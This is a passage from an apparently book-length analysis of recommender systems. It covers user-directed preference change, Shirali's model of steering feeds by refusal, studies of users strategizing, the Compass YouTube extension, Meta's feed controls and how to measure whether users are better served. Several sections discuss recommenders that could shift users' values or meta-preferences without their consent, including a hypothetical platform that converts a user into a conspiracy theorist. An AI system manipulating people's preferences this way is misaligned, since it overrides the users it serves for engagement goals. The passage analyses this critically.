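| 3 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

After three lessons, Ruth likes the guitar more than outrage. She could then delete the goal, and an ordinary ranker would keep showing her lessons. Waiting makes the change harder, because the weight on the goal needed to put a lesson first rises from about 0.27 at the start to about 0.39 after five more clips.

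In the thesis's experiments, the mechanism moved simulated users' preferences in the directions they had chosen. This is a modest result, because the simulation was built so that preferences drift towards whatever users pick. Real people may skip the guitar lessons they are recommended, or take them and find that they dislike the guitar. The drawbacks reported in the thesis are more informative.

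A ranker that follows a user's goal is, by design, less accurate about what the user likes now. In the example, each of the first three lessons is worth less to Ruth than a clip would have been. Measured by her tastes at the time, the five lessons are worth 3.2 to her in total, compared with 4.5 for five clips. A company that judged the feature by a short test of engagement would probably drop it.

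The other drawback was strong homogenisation, as users' recommendations and preferences both became more alike. This can happen when users share a goal. Suppose Omar starts at 20°, so he and Ruth are 40° apart. With ordinary rankers, he watches lessons and she watches clips, and after five items they are 60° apart. If both choose the guitar as a goal, they end up 24° apart. The underlying type of recommender may also cause some homogenisation. In a poster on an earlier version of the tool, Lucherini, Sun and Narayanan showed that content-based filtering led users with different tastes to more similar items than an ideal system that knew their true tastes did.

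If two people both learn the guitar because they want to, neither has obviously lost anything. But if millions choose from a short menu of popular goals, such as getting fit or being more productive, their feeds could become more alike than anyone intended.

### Goals that users cannot yet describe

In the example, Ruth can state her goal as a pair of numbers. Real goals are vaguer, and some involve things a person doesn't yet know how to appreciate. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the pursuit of such goals aspiration. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls two students in one of Callard's examples Brad and Jane. Brad takes a music class for the grade and doesn't mind whether he ever comes to value music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake. She doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to a symphony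 a little longer. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

Callard thinks that neither the grade nor the value of music explains what Jane is doing. Jane would sound like Brad if she cited only the grade, and she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have if she cited only its value. Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) proposes a special kind of reason for such cases, called a proleptic reason, with one side that appeals to the person as she is and another that reflects the person she is trying to become.

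Katsafanas agrees that people pursue new values in this way, but thinks ordinary reasons can explain it. He once hated running and wanted to enjoy it. At first he ran for the fresh air, the challenge and the chance to clear his mind. Running then became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and eventually he loved it for itself. He had enough reason to run at each stage, although the reasons changed. He also thinks Jane can explain herself better than Callard suggests, since she can say that music seems valuable to her and point to people she admires who love it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, criticizes her for depicting aspirants as having only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them.

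A recommender can draw on both accounts without settling this dispute. Callard's account explains why an app shouldn't wait for Ruth to describe exactly which music she wants to love, and why it may need to offer her something like Jane's chocolate. Jane would reject a reward that didn't help her appreciate music, whereas Brad wouldn't. Badges for opening lessons might therefore suit Brad and fail Ruth. Katsafanas's account suggests starting with whatever Ruth already likes about the guitar, and letting her name players she admires instead of qualities she can't yet hear.

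Aspirants also need help. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, Callard calls them "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own ideas of what is valuable are insufficient. Brown makes a similar point about self-understanding, the other part of authenticity in his account. People learn who they are partly from parents and friends, and he argues they can learn it from recommenders too. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". In Brown's view, the recommendations led her to a question, which she then answered for herself.

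Recommendations can mislead users about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah infers that she must be behaving like a conservative and pulls away from her family. Brown concludes that when a platform says it is showing something because "users like you" enjoyed it, it has to explain what makes those users similar. If Farah had known that the posts were based on her address, she would have had no reason to change anything.

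Users' self-discovery may conflict with their control over recommendations. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have heard the playlist. Brown suggests wording questions so that they reveal patterns the system has detected, for example by telling a user that she often engages with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and asking whether she would like more. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help users construct their preferences as well as ask about them. But when a system helps write the goals it will then serve, it is harder to say that the user directed the change.

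### Choosing a worldview

Economists have modelled how a person might decide what to value. In the theory of Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person can choose a new worldview for the next period, and values what she would do then at

(1 − λ) × (its value under the new worldview) + λ × (its value under her present worldview)

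The number λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to her present outlook. A lower λ means she has more of what Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

Bob's scores from the previous chapter show what this implies. In his natural state he scores being left alone 10 and exposure to conspiracy theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist he would score exposure 100. From where he now stands, becoming one is worth

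100(1 − λ) − 100λ = 100 − 200λ

for each step. This is more than 10 if λ is below 0.45, so a flexible enough Bob would volunteer. If λ is 0.6, conversion is worth −20 and he prefers to stay as he is.

Suppose the platform announces that for a long time it will show Bob nothing but conspiracy theories. Keeping his natural worldview would mean scoring every step −100, so conversion at −20 becomes attractive. Bernheim and colleagues prove in general that if an outsider bans one option for long enough, the person immediately adopts the worldview that suits the other. A tax or subsidy strong enough to dictate the person's choice has the same effect. Bob doesn't change back when the ban ends, because by his new standards staying a conspiracy theorist is worth 100 and returning to his old worldview is worth −56.

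In the model, Bob chose his new values freely at every step, but he had no say over the options, which is why the second condition, accepting how the change comes about, is also needed. The theory also assumes that satisfaction under different worldviews can be compared on a single scale, which was already doubtful when the system was adding up Bob's scores. The assumption seems more natural when Bob makes the comparison himself, but he would still have to guess what life as a conspiracy theorist would be like.

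### Can a system rely on what users want to want?

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get round their proposal by first changing a user's meta-preferences and then changing her preferences with her approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) gives some cause for concern. Participants discussed music with a recommender built on a large language model. Its analysis of their tastes helped them organise their preferences and ask for music more precisely, but the analysis was sometimes so persuasive that they readily accepted its suggestions as their own preferences. The study looked at preferences for music rather than goals for changing them, but a system that drafted Ruth's goals for her might have the same effect.

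A defender can apply the same two conditions to the goals themselves by asking whether Ruth also accepts how she came to have them. A platform can support this by asking users about their goals away from the feed, perhaps after a break, and by judging the recommender against goals they recorded before it could influence them. The second measure would remove the reward for making goals easier to satisfy, much as a fixed model of the user's original tastes removed the reward for changing those tastes. If meta-preferences are more stable, tampering with them should also take longer and be easier to notice. Users' goals would still be open to influence, as everyone's are, since parents and teachers also influence what people want to become. The more realistic worry is about an influencer that profits from the result.

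If a system tries to infer meta-preferences from behaviour instead of asking about them, its designer must also assume what counts as evidence of a meta-preference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of normative assumption is unavoidable. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* considers assistance games, which assume that a person knows her own reward function. If her words and actions conflict, the design gives the machine no reason to believe one over the other. The post proposes including meta-preferences directly, which could resolve the conflict, but the designer would still need an assumption about how to identify them.

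Giving less weight to preferences that a user disapproves of could also lead to a regress. If Ruth's liking for clips carries less weight because she disapproves of it, her disapproval might carry less weight if she disapproved of that disapproval. Ashton and Franklin allow meta-preferences at any level. Franklin and colleagues give a third-level example: people resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, and many wish they were more consistent.

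As Brown presents him, Frankfurt answers that a person can end the infinite series of higher desires by deciding to identify with a desire. The decision helps to make her who she is, rather than expressing a still higher desire. In practice, most people also run out of opinions after two or three levels, and a recommender can stop where they do. Frankfurt's answer deals with the infinite series, but it relies heavily on one decision, which Ruth makes at a particular time and in a particular mood.

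The charge that the reflective self is merely dutiful is harder to answer. Ruth's wishes about herself, like her survey answers, may only repeat what respectable people say. Katsafanas notes that Callard's examples are all conventional, since the aspirant has models to learn from and never tries to value something that nobody else does. Franklin and colleagues object to theories that identify a person's interests with what she would want after calm, informed reflection. Not everyone has the meta-preference to be governed by their calmest self, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

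People's actual and ideal preferences can differ, as an experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) shows. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, they asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people. The analysis covered 2,504 people for whom recommendations based on actual and ideal preferences differed.

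| | Article chosen for actual preference | Article chosen for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |

Khambatta and colleagues conclude that serving ideal preferences leaves users better off. Users' reports support this, but they don't fully rule out that users were answering from a sense of duty. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips than one about a paternity scandal, and someone who thinks she ought to read about finance may report being better off because she thinks she ought to be. The system also recommended articles that matched people's ideals without trying to make people enjoy those articles more.

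The best reply is that reflection can lead people to go against others' expectations as well as follow them. A second-order desire prompts Brown's lawyer to defy her parents and paint. User-directed change doesn't have to improve a person's goals, either, since an earnest person could ask a recommender to help her enjoy silly films. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Ruth loves dating shows but feels mildly that she should watch fewer, the system should probably leave them in her feed. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on welfare economics, similarly proposes using second-order preferences to refine existing welfare rankings, because they add information about what people care about and who they wish to become.

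A user's goals can also harm other people. Someone could sincerely want to feel less sympathy for immigrants and approve of every step a recommender took to bring that about. The thesis calls user-directed change an incomplete solution because of its "myopic focus on individual satisfaction". Meeting the two conditions shows only that an influence respects the user. A platform can still refuse to help, as a tutor might, and its moderation rules still apply.

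Such refusals should depend on harm, not on whether a goal seems worthwhile. Brown mentions Charles Taylor's view that authenticity is a moral ideal only if a person's second-order desires relate to publicly shared values, which would weigh against a life spent counting blades of grass. A platform that adopted this test would refuse eccentric but harmless requests and make its users even more alike.

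### Which self has the authority?

The model of changing preferences had a reward function R_θ, by which a person in cognitive state θ scores what happens. User-directed change requires another function, which one could write as

M_θ(θ′, c)

A person in state θ can rate the prospect of moving to state θ′ by method c. Second-order desires and preferences about the future concern the new state, θ′, while preference-change preferences concern the method, c. The system may help bring about a change only if the person rates that change above being left alone.

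M contains information that R lacks, so it can separate Bob from Diana. Asked about themselves, they might give these answers, all of them invented:

| Person | State when asked | State she or he wants to be in |
|---|---|---|
| Diana | Tired | Energised |
| Diana | Energised | Energised |
| Bob | Natural | Natural |
| Bob | Influenced | Influenced |

Both versions of Diana want the trainer's help, so the trainer may nudge her off the couch if she also accepts nudging as a method. The natural Bob refuses exposure, so the system leaves him alone. Most people would want these results, which improve on those from scores alone.

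The last row is the difficulty, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, for whatever reason, he wants to stay one. M has the same subscript as R because a person's wishes about herself also depend on her state. The forum post *meta preferences are weird* gives a gentler example, in which someone who grows and develops empathy will probably change her meta-preferences as well. One of the eight objectives in the previous chapter required somebody to choose a privileged state for the system to serve. User-directed change gives that choice to the user, which is better than leaving it to the designer, but it doesn't specify which of the user's selves makes it.

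The problems of the previous chapter return whether the choice is given to the present self, an earlier one, a later one or some combination of them. For example, if an earlier self decides, a goal Ruth set at twenty could bind her at forty.

The condition on methods is a partial solution. If the platform converted Bob by a method that his natural self had refused, it has no right to rely on the approval of the self it created. This would stop a platform from manufacturing consent. It doesn't help if Bob found the conspiracy theories on his own, and it would also rule out counting the later gratitude of someone who had resisted a good influence.

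Brown suggests that authenticity may also require commitment over time, since most people would not see someone who decided every week to become a new person as authentic. A system could act on this by giving more weight to a goal that Ruth repeats in different moods, both before and after she starts to change. Her wish to love the guitar might well pass this test. A goal would fail if she held it only while the feed encouraged it, but the system can detect this only if it keeps asking her and makes it easy for her to say no.

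## How users can steer a recommender, and what it costs them

Suppose Ruth has decided she wants more guitar videos and fewer outrage clips in her feed. She can change what she watches, so that the system learns something different about her, or she can tell the system what she wants with a button, a menu or a sentence. Both take effort, and changing what she watches can also mean giving up videos she would have enjoyed.

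### Steering by refusing

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what it takes to steer a feed by behaviour alone. The model starts from Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves but divides the work differently. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. Ruth can choose whether to open a video, but she has little control over when she stops watching.

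Shirali models users and the algorithm as players in a Stackelberg game, in which leaders commit to a strategy and a follower chooses its best response. Users move first by settling into habits, meaning how often they engage with each kind of item. The algorithm learns these habits and shows users whatever will keep them engaged longest. Shirali makes users the leaders because modern platforms have enough data to work out people's habits.

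The main case has two kinds of items, tempting and valued. Tempting items hold every user's attention for longer. Some users still get more out of the valued items, while the rest prefer the tempting ones. What a person wants can also change between sessions. In one of Shirali's examples, someone plays calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Those songs are a temptation during working hours but may be exactly what she wants in the evening.

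Suppose outrage clips hold Ruth for 10 minutes on average and guitar lessons for 4. She opens every lesson and a fraction f of the clips. Offering her a clip then earns the algorithm 10f minutes on average, and offering a lesson earns it 4. Lessons win only if

10f < 4, or f < 0.4

so she has to refuse more than 60% of the clips. Refusing half of them might feel like real restraint, but it would change nothing, because a clip would still earn 5 minutes. If clips held her for 40 minutes, she would have to refuse more than 90%. The weaker her control over when she stops, the stricter she has to be about starting.

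Other users can make this harder. When a session begins, the algorithm can't yet distinguish Ruth from users who want something else. Suppose half of all users want what she wants, and the other half prefer clips but will also watch lessons. Even if everyone like Ruth refused every clip, users would watch an opening clip for 5 minutes on average and an opening lesson for 4. An algorithm that maximized watch time on the opening item alone would therefore start with a clip, and Ruth could only refuse it. Because users who prefer clips never refuse one, her refusal would distinguish her from them, and the algorithm would show her lessons from then on.

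### How far ahead she has to look

Refusing has a price. Suppose a lesson is worth 5 to Ruth and a clip is worth 4. If she refuses the opening clip she loses 4 at once, and then gains 1 on every later item, because she gets a lesson where she would have had a clip. She breaks even after four more items. Counting the one she refused, she has to care about at least five items for steering to be worthwhile. This is what Shirali calls the critical horizon:

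critical horizon = value of lesson / (value of lesson − value of clip) = 5/(5 − 4) = 5

The formula applies when, as in the example, other users' habits leave Ruth no way to get lessons from the start. If she looks less far ahead than the formula requires, her best plan is to watch every clip. The algorithm then keeps showing her clips, and in Shirali's terms it has aligned her with its objective instead of being aligned with hers. Her loss grows with every item, whereas a user who looks far enough ahead loses only once.

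Shirali also considers a platform with a button for showing disinterest. Pressing it takes a little effort and brings the user no direct reward. Suppose that effort is a loss of 0.1 for Ruth. Pressing the button shows the algorithm who she is, so she no longer has to do so by refusing everything. She can press it at the opening clip and still watch such clips just under 40% of the time. Her initial loss falls from 4 to 2.5 (60% of the clip's value, plus 0.1 for the press), and the critical horizon falls from 5 items to 3.5.

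| Value of a clip (a lesson is worth 5) | Loss per item if she never steers | Critical horizon without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.6 |

Users need the most foresight to steer a recommender when steering improves each item only slightly. Ruth loses almost nothing by refusing clips if they are nearly worthless to her. But if clips are nearly as good as lessons, she needs a lot of patience to gain a little per item, though these gains add up over thousands of items. The button helps most in these harder cases.

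The cost of pressing the button only makes it less useful, since the horizon is shortest when a press costs almost nothing. In the example where a clip is worth 4, a button that cost 1.6 or more would not help. Even when the cost is low, Ruth still has to refuse more than 60% of the clips. The button gives the algorithm better information but doesn't change its objective, which is to maximise engagement. Even with perfect information about who she is, the algorithm would go back to clips if they still held her for longer on average. Shirali notes that a platform could reduce the burden on users more directly by changing the objective.

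This result is theoretical, and some of its assumptions idealize the user. She knows what every item is worth to her, and her system 2 fully controls whether she engages. On a feed that plays the next video automatically, a user can refuse a video only by swiping it away after it has started, when system 1 may already be interested. The burden on a real user is probably heavier than the formula implies.

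### People who train their feeds

Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary users try to steer recommenders. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that most would not, and that any such behaviour would be fairly limited, because people have little capacity to work out how a recommender will respond.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a music player they had built to test whether people's beliefs about an algorithm change how they behave. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study concerned the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention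 to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between the groups had to come from what they believed about the algorithm.

People who were told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among people who were told about listening time. Participants don't seem to have simply followed a hint, because the message about listening time didn't mention the rating buttons, and people who read it still rated 3.0 fewer songs than people who received no information. They seem to have reasoned that ratings would no longer count for much.

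The promise of personal recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. This resembles the sacrifice in Shirali's model, since they apparently gave up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether people ever "talk" to the algorithms on their own platforms or hide things from them. About 47% gave answers that clearly described doing so. That figure is shaky because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its count had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten attempts. The answers themselves are more convincing. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others held back likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds, kept several YouTube accounts, or opened links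 in a private window.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper by three of the same researchers, shows why holding back can make sense. In one example, a user enjoys a few comedy videos unlike the rest of what she watches. If she clicks on them, the platform may misjudge her general taste, so she does better to skip them, and the platform also ends up better off. Other cases turn out less well. In a 2023 model by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, as Cen and colleagues summarise it, strategic users can come to exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, which affects minorities in particular.

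Steering complicates the inference methods described earlier, which treat a like as evidence about the item. If Ruth likes a dull guitar video to get better ones, her like is partly a request for future recommendations. What it means depends on what she thinks the algorithm does with likes, so its meaning may change when the algorithm changes. Cen and colleagues point out that a company could launch a new ranker, see likes go up, and conclude that people prefer it, when they actually enjoy its recommendations less and are pressing the like button more often to get different ones.

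Users also try to steer one another's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what others would see. Some do it to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. This can work in theory because many recommenders infer one person's tastes from those of others. A recommender that explores too little may never learn the tastes of a small group, and will then show its members whatever is popular. If enough mainstream users engage with a niche item, the system learns the minority's tastes too. These users have to engage enough to affect what the system learns, but not so much that it misclassifies them as members of the minority.

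Fedorova and colleagues tried this on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They picked ten niche books and altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular titles. To each of these records they added one of the ten books, plus engagement with an earlier book by one, three or seven of the ten authors. A recommender trained on the altered data served the niche readers much better, with little loss of accuracy overall. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers. The researchers also found that such a protest can benefit a platform that aims only for engagement, because the protesters engage more than they otherwise would.

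### Compass

A user could avoid much of this work if software did it for her. Three researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Washington built such a tool, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. *Compass* describes how it works. If Ruth installed it, the steps would be as follows:

1. She types a short title, such as "guitar lessons", and marks it "See More". A language model expands the title into a list of the kinds of video that would count. She marks a second preference, "strangers behaving badly", as "Avoid".
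2. YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, which gives Compass time to examine each one before she reaches it. A model turns the video's title, tags and other text, together with three still images, into a written description. Compass then calculates how closely the description matches each of her preferences.
3. When a match is uncertain, Compass asks her, while the video is playing, whether this is the sort of thing she meant. It uses her answer to update the list.
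4. Compass also suggests new preferences. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to create an "Avoid" preference for them. From time to time it shows her a summary of what she has been watching.
5. If fewer than 6% of her videos over the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender treats them as her taste. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

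The background tab automates what the listener with the Blink-182 song did by hand. Ruth can steer her feed without having to sit through lessons she doesn't feel like watching or remember to refuse clips. However, YouTube also records her as having watched videos she never saw, so widespread use of the extension would make behavioural data even harder to interpret.

In a separate test on 408 pairs of preferences and videos, expanding a title into a list made the matching worse. With the bare title and no example videos, Compass's method scored a relevant video above an irrelevant one about 90% of the time, compared with about 84% with the expanded list. The researchers accepted this small loss in accuracy because users can read, understand and correct the list.

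The researchers then ran a field study with 15 people over 10 days. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a reduced version that let them state preferences and press a button to realign the feed, but they had to remember to do so. Each person used the system for up to five half-hour sessions.

| Average per person | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
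| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated watching and liking | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Feeling of control over the feed (rating) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The figure of 0.14 represents a single refinement by one person out of seven. Participants with the reduced version had started by writing about as many preferences as the others, so they were interested but forgot to refine them. One lost track of the system altogether and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements inside the feed rather than on the settings page.

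The difference in content is less surprising, because Compass put much of that content in the feeds, both by simulating watching and by inserting 107 videos directly. The watch-time figures are more informative. Matching videos made up a larger share of Compass users' watch time than of their feeds, which suggests that users had asked for things they were glad to watch.

Compass did not significantly change how much unwanted content people saw. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant in so small a group. Feeds under the reduced version started lower and improved by about six percentage points more per session, so the gap might have narrowed in a longer study. The participants came from a university population, mostly through personal connections, and used desktop computers, although people watch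 short videos mainly on phones. The researchers describe their results as suggestive.

### What the platforms offer

Compass works around the platform, but over the past year several platforms have added ways for users to make requests directly. Instagram began testing a panel called Your Algorithm in October 2025 and opened it in December to all U.S. users for Reels, its short-video feed, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. The panel shows the topics the system has inferred. Users can add or remove topics and look at sample videos for each.

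In June 2026 Instagram extended the panel to its main feed and its Explore page. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained why in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He wrote that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this stopped working as recommended posts from accounts they didn't follow took over. Language models can now describe clusters of posts in ordinary words, so users can read and correct a list of their inferred interests. This list resembles the editable profiles from the chapter on inference, although in that proposal the recommender could use only the written profile.

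Facebook introduced its version on 13 October 2026. As Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, users can type what they want to see more or less of into a chatbot prompt, for both the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. This addresses an old weakness of such buttons, which is that they don't record the user's reasons. If Ruth taps "Not interested" under a clip of a man shouting at a waiter, her tap doesn't show whether she objects to shouting, restaurants or that account.

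On Threads, Meta's text-based network, requests that users make through the Dear Algo and Your Algo controls last for one, three or seven days. A short period suits someone who wants to follow a tournament. But Ruth, who wants to learn the guitar, would have to renew a three-day request about 120 times a year. Expiry does have one advantage for her, since her request won't keep shaping her feed long after she has stopped caring about the guitar.

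Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists these features alongside many older ones. The last column below adds what Ruth might do with each.

| Control | What a user can express | Ruth's use |
|---|---|---|
| Interested / Not interested | A reaction to one recommended post | Reject a clip |
| Hidden Words | Words and emojis to keep out | Hide captions with "meltdown" |
| Snooze | No suggested posts for 30 days | Take a break from strangers' posts |
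| Political and sensitive content settings | Limits on a broad category | Little |
| Your Algorithm / Dear Algo | Topics to see more or less of | Ask for guitar lessons |
| Favourites, custom feeds | Accounts or topics for a separate feed | Build a feed of guitar teachers |
| Daily Time Limit, Sleep Mode | How long and when to use the app | Get a reminder after 20 minutes |

These controls differ in how firmly they bind the system. Hidden Words is a rule. If a suggested post's caption contains a hidden word, the post doesn't appear. "Not interested" is evidence, which Meta says its recommendation systems "take into account". Like Shirali's user with the button, a user who gives evidence provides the system with more information, but how the system uses it depends on its objective and on everything else it has recorded. If Ruth asks for fewer clips and then watches the next three to the end,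 a system that treats her request as evidence has three new observations that count against it. A rule would protect her from that, but the rules on the list use crude categories. Hiding "meltdown", for example, would miss most outrage clips and block some news about nuclear power.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind the newest controls are. When Meta launched Dear Algo, which let Threads users make requests that lasted three days, it did not disclose how it weighed those requests against other signals or what happened when two of them conflicted, as PPC Land noted in *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

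TikTok and YouTube let people mark videos as not interesting, and YouTube also has a dislike button. Earlier research suggests that this negative feedback has limited effect, at least on YouTube. *Compass* cites that research as its reason for deleting unwanted videos itself.

### Topics or values

Most of these controls concern topics. Meta describes Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter preferences for "interest topics". Mosseri called topics "only the start" and said Instagram was working on requests for people, moods and types of content.

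Ruth can ask for guitar lessons by choosing a topic, but outrage is closer to a manner of presentation. Clips about parking, dogs and weddings can all invite her to despise a stranger, and removing any of those topics would also remove videos she doesn't object to. She avoids the clips because she wants to think well of people, and that reason is even harder to express as a list of interests. The value sliders in an earlier chapter come closer to expressing it. None of the controls lets her express her meta-preference either.

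Facebook's prompt accepts ordinary sentences, so Ruth could type that she wants to think well of strangers. How much this helps depends on what the system turns the sentence into. If the system reduces it to the topic "kindness", she may get videos of people giving money to the homeless on camera, which might not help her think better of strangers.

The interface is only part of the problem. Compass let people write anything, and they mostly wrote topics too, such as "Beatles History" and "New York Restaurants". Some asked to avoid low-quality, violent or AI-generated videos, which reflects their standards more than a topic does. But participants seldom mentioned how varied their feeds were, how fast the videos came, or whether they were watching compulsively. The researchers suggest that prompts inside a feed direct attention to whatever is on the screen, but those prompts also kept people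 refining their preferences. A settings page leaves more room to think about values, but people forget that it exists.

Unlike the platforms' other controls, a time limit lets Ruth act directly on her regret about a half hour of clips. But Meta's daily limit is only a reminder. System 1 can dismiss it in a second, so the limit depends on her restraint when she has the least of it.

### Few people use the controls

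Platforms have offered feed controls for years, but research that *Compass* reviews finds them badly underused. Many people never discover the settings, and those who do tend to forget about them. Where platforms let people build their own feeds, only a small fraction do. Participants with the reduced version of Compass realigned their feeds less than twice each on average, even though researchers had paid them, installed the system for them and explained it.

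Forgetting is one reason, and another is that people often can't see whether a control has done anything. Users of item-level buttons have to guess what the system will infer from a tap, and a single tap may change nothing noticeable. In the field study, people with the full version of Compass pressed YouTube's own like and dislike buttons significantly more than other participants. The researchers attribute this to visibility, because with Compass a press could make a new preference appear on the screen.

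The real-time updates Facebook promises may therefore matter as much as the freedom to use plain language. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* adds that people may have less reason to manipulate the system through their behaviour if they can say what they want and see how the system has interpreted it. Ruth could stop liking dull guitar videos, and her likes would become better evidence of what she enjoys.

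But a quick response is the easiest part. Ruth's feed can fill with guitar lessons a minute after she asks for them, then drift back over the following weeks as she keeps stopping to watch people shout at waiters. She would have to notice the drift and ask again. Compass checks for drift continuously, at least for the things people want more of, but it is a research prototype that works on one feed in a desktop browser. On the platforms themselves, users still have to do most of the checking.

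## Testing whether users are better served

Suppose a platform gives Ruth a new feed meant to suit her better, and she is still using it three months later. The feed may be helping her learn the guitar, or it may just be harder to put down. She may also have come to like outrage clips and stopped minding that she watches them. A good test has to distinguish these outcomes, so Lerman recommends measuring behaviour, preferences and values separately.

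### What each measure can miss

In-feed surveys ask about one item while the user still remembers it, such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. The answers depend heavily on the wording. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

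At one platform, predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. A ranker can therefore raise predicted satisfaction without raising actual satisfaction, so a test needs new answers from users.

Regret covers a whole evening or week, so it can register the half hour of clips that Ruth enjoyed one at a time. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define it for recommended outings as

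regret = value of the best available alternative − value of what the person did

If Ruth spent the evening watching clips, which was worth 3 to her, and practising would have been worth 5, her regret is 2. Regret can also be low because every option was poor, so Uğurel and Yabe also check whether an outing is likely to be worthwhile at all. The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe the evening Ruth didn't have. Uğurel and Yabe used simulated travellers for this reason, while a survey has to rely on Ruth to imagine that evening.

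Well-being scales ask about life in general. The WHO-5, a common one, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, well rested and interested in daily life. These are things people care about, but a feed has to compete with work, health and sleep to affect them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a simple survey of two groups needs about

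people per group = 15.7/d²

which is 6,300 for a difference of 0.05 and 17,400 for a difference of 0.03.

Even studies with large samples often find no effect on well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect general well-being. An average can also hide a large effect on a few users, since a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and none for the rest.

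A platform can measure retention for every user. But besides the problem of habit, retention can make a success look like a failure. A job seeker who finds work through a recommender has less reason to come back, and the same may be true of Ruth once she can play her songs. For some services, the outcome that matters happens off the platform. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two randomised experiments with job recommenders and tracks users from clicks to applications to hires.

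Progress towards a goal the user set beforehand is the measure closest to her deeper values, because she chose the standard before the feed could influence it. But people may set goals out of duty, and they more readily name goals that are easy to count. Ruth can more easily check whether she can play three songs by the summer than whether she thinks better of strangers. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences, since people often lack access to the processes behind their intuitive choices.

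The table shows what each measure might register for the three possible Ruths.

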